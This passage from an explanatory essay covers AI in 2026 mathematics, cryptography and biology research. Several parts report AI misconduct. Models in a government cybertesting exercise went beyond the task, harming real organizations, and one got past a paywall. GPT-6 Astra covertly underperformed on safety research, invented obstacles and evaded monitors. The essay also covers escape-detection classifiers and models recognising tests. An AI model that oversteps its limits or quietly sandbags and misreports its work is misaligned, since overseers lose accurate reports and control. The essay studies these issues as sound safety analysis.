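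Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

Calling these attempts to gain power would be an exaggeration. Each model was trying to finish a small assigned task. The cybersecurity cases also came from tests in which the testers asked for attacks and switched off the usual safeguards, and mathematicians don't use Claude under those conditions.

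They do undermine one hope for narrow tools, that a narrow goal is enough. Like AlphaGo, these models had a narrow goal, but they had access to the whole internet instead of a narrow set of moves. When a model got past a paywall to reach some data, it found a way around an obstacle, which is a very small example of what Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

Developers can instead restrict the actions an agent can take. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had a stored copy of the internet, which lets an agent read about fluids but not submit a form to the police. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, and alerts a person. A stored copy is more dependable because it has no live website to attack, while a classifier has to recognize each bad action.

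### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

If these models aren't narrow, their safety has to come from something else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder kinds.

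METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

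The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Both sides of the argument about narrow tools can use this conclusion. Models that were very good at mathematics still lacked the abilities a catastrophe would require, which supports Ngo's claim that a model can have one without the other. But a safety case based on what models can't do stops holding as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

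### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

STEM AI could be tested directly by training two models with the same computing power, one on everything and the other only on mathematics, code and physical science, with information about people removed. Both would then try open problems chosen in advance, like Epoch AI's. If the second model solved nearly as many as the first, science wouldn't require knowledge of people. If it did much worse, the cause could be the missing information about people or just the smaller amount of text, so the test would also need a third model, trained on an equally small random sample of the first model's data.

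It would be cheaper to take one strong model and remove its tools. Suppose it solves 30 of 100 problems with live internet access, long-term memory and a team of other agents. If it still solves 28 working alone, with a stored copy of the internet and no memory between problems, the removed capabilities contribute little to mathematics, and developers could leave them out. With only 100 problems, a gap of two or even ten could easily be chance, so the experimenters would want several hundred.

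A laboratory could test Bengio's proposal in a similar way. In one set of experiments, an agent would choose each round itself, as GPT-5 did for Ginkgo. In a second set, a system without goals would only predict the results of possible recipes, and a short fixed program would pick those with the most uncertain or most promising results. If both reached the same cost per gram after testing the same number of recipes, that kind of research wouldn't need an agent. However, finding a cheaper recipe is a well-defined task, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns projects that last for years and keep changing direction.

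The most informative experiment would measure whether models that gain scientific skill also gain the dangerous habits. Developers could train one copy of a model further on nothing but Lean proofs, then give it and the original copy ordinary tasks in a sealed environment with temptations, such as a stray password or a dataset behind a paywall. If the further-trained copy broke more rules, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If it broke no more than the original, even after large gains in skill, Ngo's view would look better. Models may recognize tests more often than their developers believe, which Anthropic's risk report lists as a difficulty with tests like this. The experiment could therefore make a model look safe when it behaves well only because it suspects a test.

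## Can people check and understand superhuman results?

Checking a model's answers works even if the model can recognize when it is being tested, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the model's goals. So people might be able to rely on a system far more capable than they are, provided they can check each result.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a hard test of this idea. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released it as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading that much would take over seven years at five minutes a page and eight hours a day.

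The developers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. He gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning:

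for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Other statements are too long to check at a glance. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

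For the Riemann hypothesis, this question was easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. Sutherland (2026) reproduces the two-line statement in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. When Buzzard tried this with a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had generated, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, but dozens of people managed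 it. The check would have been much less convincing if Anthropic alone had been able to run it.

Buzzard's third concern is that code can compile but prove the wrong thing. An AI could have redefined a key term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that a familiar-looking statement became trivial. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched that statement.

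Finally, the proof might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. This had happened four months earlier, in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the false proof to a mistake in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after the report. The proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there.

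Lean now comes with several additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming a standard form of set theory is consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof, under heavy supervision from the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. So part of the evidence for Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes from a program that Claude also wrote.

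Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. All of them worked from an exported copy that couldn't run any code, which protected them from anything malicious in the original files. In Sutherland's tests, the con-leche checker took a little over three minutes and nanoda took about 28. The proof could be wrong only if several separately written programs all missed the error, which is very unlikely.

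### A certified proof that nobody had read

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. The Riemann proof met that standard on November 21, but it had barely begun to meet William Thurston's standard of clarity and understanding. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Four days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete human explanation.

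By coincidence, on the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers could follow Masullo's argument, but they couldn't be sure it was right the way they could with Alpöge's proof, which gave them no argument to follow. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it and had told Vakil.

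The AI models were useful here even though nobody had proved them reliable, because when a model flags a specific step as faulty, a mathematician can usually check that step without trusting the model. The result is harder to interpret when a model reads 940 pages and finds no errors.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof that accompanies a paper can be correct even when the proof in the paper is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, so Lean accepted a different proof from the written one.

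They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One step in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. Another step has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and the theorem holds in any case because Lean checked a proof of it. The differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse part of the argument. A mathematician who borrows the m + 4 estimate from the paper is relying on something the Lean result doesn't establish.

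They also argue that no general method can translate mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Like the limits on proof search, this limit applies to methods that must handle every possible text. An expert can still compare one paper with its Lean code line by line, though this is slow for a long paper.

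### Why safety is harder to state than a theorem

A formal check also needs an exact statement of what to check. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines because Mathlib has exact definitions of the zeta function and everything it depends on. No comparable definitions exist for "this system will not harm people." Somebody would have to decide what counts as harm, whether it includes harm done by a person who follows the system's advice, how far into the future to look, and what to compare the outcome with. The statement would also need a mathematical model of the people involved, which is already a problem for proposals for guaranteed-safe AI.

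Mistakes in a safety statement are also harder to notice. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is too strong, so every attempt to prove it would fail, and eventually somebody would look for the reason. He also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that, as far as he knew, nobody had carefully checked. Buzzard considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that those definitions are right. This makes sense, because leaving a group off the list or defining one wrongly would probably make the theorem false.

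It is also easy to write a safety statement that is too weak. Suppose a hospital wants software that never gives a patient too much of a drug, and its engineers write this as "no single dose exceeds 10 milligrams." A program that gives 10 milligrams every minute, or 600 milligrams an hour, satisfies the statement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

Real software has failed in a related way. jmason.ie (2026) describes a program that had been proved correct in Lean and was then tested 105 million times with Claude's help. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unavailable; nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

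Narrower properties are easier to state. For example, "this program never opens a network connection" concerns only what the program does on its own computer. Proving this would be useful, but it would rule out only one way of causing harm.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Even a perfect check shows only that an answer is right. People have to learn the idea behind it to judge where else that idea might work, and it isn't obvious that they can learn from a system much better than they are. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero and four of the world's best chess players.

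AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The team treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers and looked for directions that distinguished the plans AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected. They kept only concepts that contained something missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

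| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, a grandmaster would have moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then moved it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the defense around the opponent's king so much that, in one line, White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever." On puzzles about this concept, the same player went from no correct answers out of four to two.

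This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practiced without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One player found AlphaZero's move for one concept before the lesson, then missed it on another puzzle afterward. People can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the experiment doesn't show how many, because the team had already discarded those that another program couldn't learn.

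### The race to simplify AI proofs

Since October 2026, mathematicians have been working on a much larger scale to understand AI's results. After OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, people competed to find the simplest version. Kevin Barreto, whose version was three pages long, said he had been aiming for more elementary methods and that its shortness was a side effect.

AI does much of this simplifying too. Ben Green says "no human originality is claimed" for the version he worked out with GPT-6 Astra. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Instead, he asks a model to explain the new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. Filling in the details is a good test of the explanation, because it will often expose a wrong one.

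The Riemann proof was much harder to shorten. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code and the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried to delete unused code automatically but removed only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions they had rewritten with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the short version proves the same five theorems and that six checkers accept it. By Jay's rough conversion, it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, which is not much longer than the draft Conrad had been reading.

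People now have at least an outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 parts and locates the difficulty in one estimate about sums over prime numbers. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis use well-understood methods. Rubinstein's own guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. A guide like this can also differ from the proof Lean checked, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did, so readers have to check the guide as well.

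### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Many useful answers have no equivalent of Lean to check them. In those cases, being right more often than any expert isn't enough reason to trust a superhuman system, as Go shows.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it was searching deeply enough to be superhuman, though training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet even amateurs could beat them. Human experts learned the opponents' strategy and used it to consistently beat many superhuman programs.

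The main weakness involves groups of stones that form a loop. KataGo misjudges whether such a group is in danger, which amateurs easily learn to do. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker completely, but after further training the attacker won up to 92% of its games.
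- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. A new attacker then won 81% of its games, after training with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program.
- They built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, and it lost to the same type of attack.

More search helped but didn't solve the problem. With 65,536 simulations a move, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training, the program from the nine-round defense still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker it had faced. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn about positions that neither side would choose.

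Go programs should have been easy to defend against attack, because they are far stronger than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and the developers knew exactly which weakness to fix. They still had gaps, so we should expect similar ones in systems that design drugs or give advice, where nobody has a complete list of possible inputs.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such gaps. If a system gives a dangerously wrong answer to one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but anyone who discovers one of the bad questions can ask it repeatedly. A search can also find these errors without anyone intending harm. Suppose a program searches a million molecules for the one a prediction model rates safest. If the model badly overrates the safety of one in 10,000, the search will include about 100 overrated molecules, any of which could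 rank first.

In mathematics, an unreliable prover mostly wastes computing time, because Lean rejects its bad proofs. In fields without such a checker, people may act on a bad answer before anyone notices the mistake. Even with a superhuman system, it therefore still makes sense to take the usual precautions for fallible experts, such as running a small trial before a large one and avoiding irreversible steps.

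## Risks from the results: cryptography, biology and AI research

Checking protects people from wrong answers, but correct answers can also do harm. If a program finds a way to read encrypted messages, anyone who gets hold of the method can use it, even if the program has no aims of its own. Making the program a narrow tool wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the result. Correct results could also speed up AI research, which would leave people less time to deal with other risks.

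### How lattice encryption works

Encryption depends on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA, which protects much of the internet, works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but can't recover them from the product in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could recover them, but nobody has built one. NIST, the US standards agency, has already chosen replacements, known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

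Lattice encryption protects secret numbers by publishing slightly wrong totals. Suppose two secret numbers satisfy 3x + 5y = 31 and 4x + y = 13. School algebra gives x = 2 and y = 5. If the published totals are 32 and 12 instead, an attacker can still solve the equations and round to the right answer. With hundreds of unknowns, and totals that wrap around like the hours on a clock, solving the equations magnifies the small errors so much that rounding no longer gives the right answer. The attacker then has to find the grid point closest to the published totals, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

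Keys made from hundreds of unrelated equations would be large and slow to use. The standards therefore use structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine many others through a repeating pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks did not use that pattern and worked as if structured lattices were as hard to break as unstructured ones.

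### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

An internal version of Claude found a way to exploit the pattern. Anthropic published four papers on November 30, 2026, with proofs checked in Lean. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes an attack that a quantum computer could run, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two of Claude's earlier results, from July: an attack that significantly weakens the proposed signature scheme HAWK, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

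The November attack is "quasi-polynomial". Its running time grows much more slowly than an exponential one as n, the size of each structured part of the lattice, increases. A simplified comparison shows the difference:

| n | Exponential attack, 2^n steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |

Doubling n squares the work for the exponential attack but increases it much less for the other attack. Designers who increased n to make these systems safer would therefore gain far less security than they had expected.

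The real attack would take far more operations than the last column suggests, because the number also depends on constants and on k, the number of structured parts. Two weeks before publishing the results, Anthropic sent them to several outside cryptographers, who assessed them as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest keys in the standards. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

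ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and get stronger by increasing k, whereas the attack gains its advantage as n grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson's view that the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation that a larger k requires. The reviewers expect the attack to improve soon, but don't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. They also distinguish this attack from some slightly faster ones that resulted from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

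The reviewers still recommended moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort. They also encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics. If each of two schemes had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. These statements are compatible because NIST was judging the keys people use now, while Anthropic was judging how the mathematics might develop.

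### Unpublished weaknesses in encryption now in use

Two days after the lattice papers, US officials announced the more worrying news that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect some encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified systems, separately told the operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

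These messages are consistent if the danger is to data that must stay secret for years, though Kobie (2026) took them to conflict in *Confused by warnings?*. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, a switch to new encryption is already late if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch takes, and z is how many years it will be until attackers can break the old encryption. With x = 10, y = 4 and z = 12, the switch should have begun two years ago, even though no attack will work for another 12 years.

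Many people confused these discoveries with the lattice results. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, told reporters that the discoveries were new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026).

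A weakness in an encryption system may still be impractical to exploit. Suppose the best attack takes 2^128 steps and a new idea reduces this to 2^100. The attack now takes 268 million times fewer steps, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Nobody has published the real figures. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

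### How long secrecy can last

The companies handled the two sets of findings differently. Anthropic gave outside experts two weeks with the lattice results and then published everything. Even in that short time, rumors spread that RSA had been broken, and a cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of the main paper's title, a digital fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Another user worked out the title by having Gemini and Claude Fable guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

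For the other findings, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery, and they have restricted their models from helping customers find new attacks on common encryption. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for such work and whether to require that it see significant findings first.

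There is good reason to keep a method for breaking encryption secret, because replacing encryption takes years and a published method would help attackers throughout that time. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw, by contrast, within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to finish replacing the encryption in their systems in the first half of 2027. The US government's deadline is 2030 or 2031 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

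Secrecy is unlikely to last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are of general ability, so a rival might need longer to make these discoveries, but a delay of several years would be surprising. Secrecy can give defenders a head start, but probably not enough time to finish the switch.

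Secrecy also makes the head start harder to use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that officials have not named the affected algorithms, so organizations have to guess, and that rushed upgrades can take important systems down. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. The pause creates a similar problem. Cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it, and the reviewers of the lattice papers had asked AI companies to share which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Companies can't provide that evidence if they have stopped testing. A compromise would be to continue the research under tight security, name the systems people should replace first, and keep the methods secret.

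### What tests of biological risk can detect

A biological attack requires slow, unreliable laboratory work, whereas an attack on encryption is software that anyone can copy. This work delays an attacker less than a drug company, though, because an attacker doesn't need a phase 3 trial or a regulator's approval. Defense is also slower than in cryptography, because people can't gain immunity as quickly as they can update software.

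AI companies try to measure this risk before they release a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

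A jump like the one in mathematics in 2026 could happen in biology between one model and the next, and tests of the earlier model would give little warning. Testing each new model before release would still catch the jump before the public had access, provided the tests measured the right ability. It would not protect against misuse by people inside the company or by anyone who stole the model.

The best direct evidence on the lower threshold comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

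The result is reassuring about those models, because many people had expected written advice to make a large difference. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even a difference of ten finishers with AI to five without it could have been due to chance. The models also dated from mid-2025, before any language model had produced a new proof of an Erdős problem. And a trial with novices can't show how much a model would help an expert, which matters more for the higher threshold. Repeating the trial with current models, more participants and some easier tasks would be much more informative.

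### How AI could speed up AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would soon far surpass human intelligence. This could happen even if the machine had no ambitions, because a company could drive the process by repeatedly asking its best model to help build the next one.

How quickly this happens depends on how much each generation of models helps build the next. Suppose the first generation takes people 12 months, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after. The gaps are then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total stays below 24 months however many generations follow. If each generation cuts the time by only 10%, the first ten take about 78 months, compared with 120 with no speedup. If each generation halves the time per unit of work but the next takes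 twice as much work, the gap stays at 12 months.

Work that AI can't speed up also limits the gain. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.35 times for f = 0.26 and ten times for f = 0.9. The last few human tasks can therefore limit the pace considerably, and automating most of the work may speed up research less than people expect. Training a large model also takes weeks or months on scarce chips, however good the researchers are.

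### What the companies have measured

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The tasks Claude leads also still take time, and a person may spend a long time checking the results. The 1.35 in the example is therefore closer to an upper limit on the direct gain than to an estimate of it.

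The amount of code that AI writes is even weaker evidence that AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae. AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company reported that month that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

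Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while the head of an AI company has reasons to make its progress sound exciting. But the interview is more recent. Both accounts could be true if progress is getting harder, since AI might be doing a lot of useful work just to keep the index rising at its old rate.

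Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests how well AI models do this. In October 2026 they reported results on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing.

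A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could therefore learn as much with 43% of the computing, at least on tasks like these. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That rate implies that models at the start of the period were about a quarter as efficient as the experts' best attempts. If the trend lasted another year, efficiency would rise 16-fold, but less than a year of data on eight tasks is weak evidence for that forecast.

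TasteVal partly answers the objection that AI can search but can't judge what is worth trying. It shows that models can judge experiments well once somebody has set the question, but not that they can choose the question themselves. TheoPhysEval's physicists thought agents chose questions badly.

This evidence makes a modest speed-up likely. A runaway speed-up is possible but has not been demonstrated. Its clearest sign would be a capability index that rose faster and faster while computing power and staff stayed the same. Companies could publish these figures without revealing how their models work.

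### Whether safety research can be checked

AI that speeds up research could speed up safety research too. Many people hope models will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Thousands of agents could look for flaws in a training method at the same time, much as thousands worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. Whether this works depends partly on how well people can check the answers.

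| Safety question | How well can people check an answer? |
|---|---|
| Does a monitor catch harmful actions that testers planted? | Well, by counting |
| Does a method for reading a network find a fact that researchers inserted? | Well, because they know the fact |
| Will a model behave well when it believes nobody is watching? | Only indirectly |
| How should a model act when people's interests conflict? | Poorly, because people disagree about the answer |

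Researchers can turn some of the harder questions into easier ones by planting the problem themselves. For example, they could train 100 models, give 50 of them a hidden fault, and ask an AI researcher to build a detector that finds the faulty ones. They can then score the detector automatically and use the score to guide a search. But natural faults may not look like planted ones. A detector that finds 49 of the 50 may have learned to recognize how people insert faults, which would be another case of specification gaming.

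Research on AI capabilities is usually easier to score than safety research, for example by the share of programming problems a model solves or how quickly it trains. If AI speeds up work with clear scores more than work without them, capabilities will get further ahead of safety even if a company assigns equal numbers of agents to both. Better ways to score safety research would therefore be valuable even before anyone knows which safety methods work.

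### Covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra

An AI system can also do safety research badly without anyone noticing. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety work without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

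OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety tasks sound bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. So the main problem is the concealment, and the finding is not evidence that the model was trying to keep AI unsafe. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

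A model that stops trying without reporting it can do more harm in safety research than in mathematics, where it only leaves a theorem unproved, because safety researchers often treat a failed attempt as evidence about the idea being tested. If a model abandons a promising way to detect deception and reports that it didn't work, researchers may drop the idea and never learn that it was sound. Repeating the work with a different company's model would help, as would asking for the code and raw results of every failed attempt.

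OpenAI's matched tasks are a useful check because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. Researchers only have to change a task's description and see whether the quality of the model's work changes. But the comparison can't detect a model that deliberately underperforms by the same amount under both descriptions, and a model that recognizes the test could hide the difference by doing its best on both.
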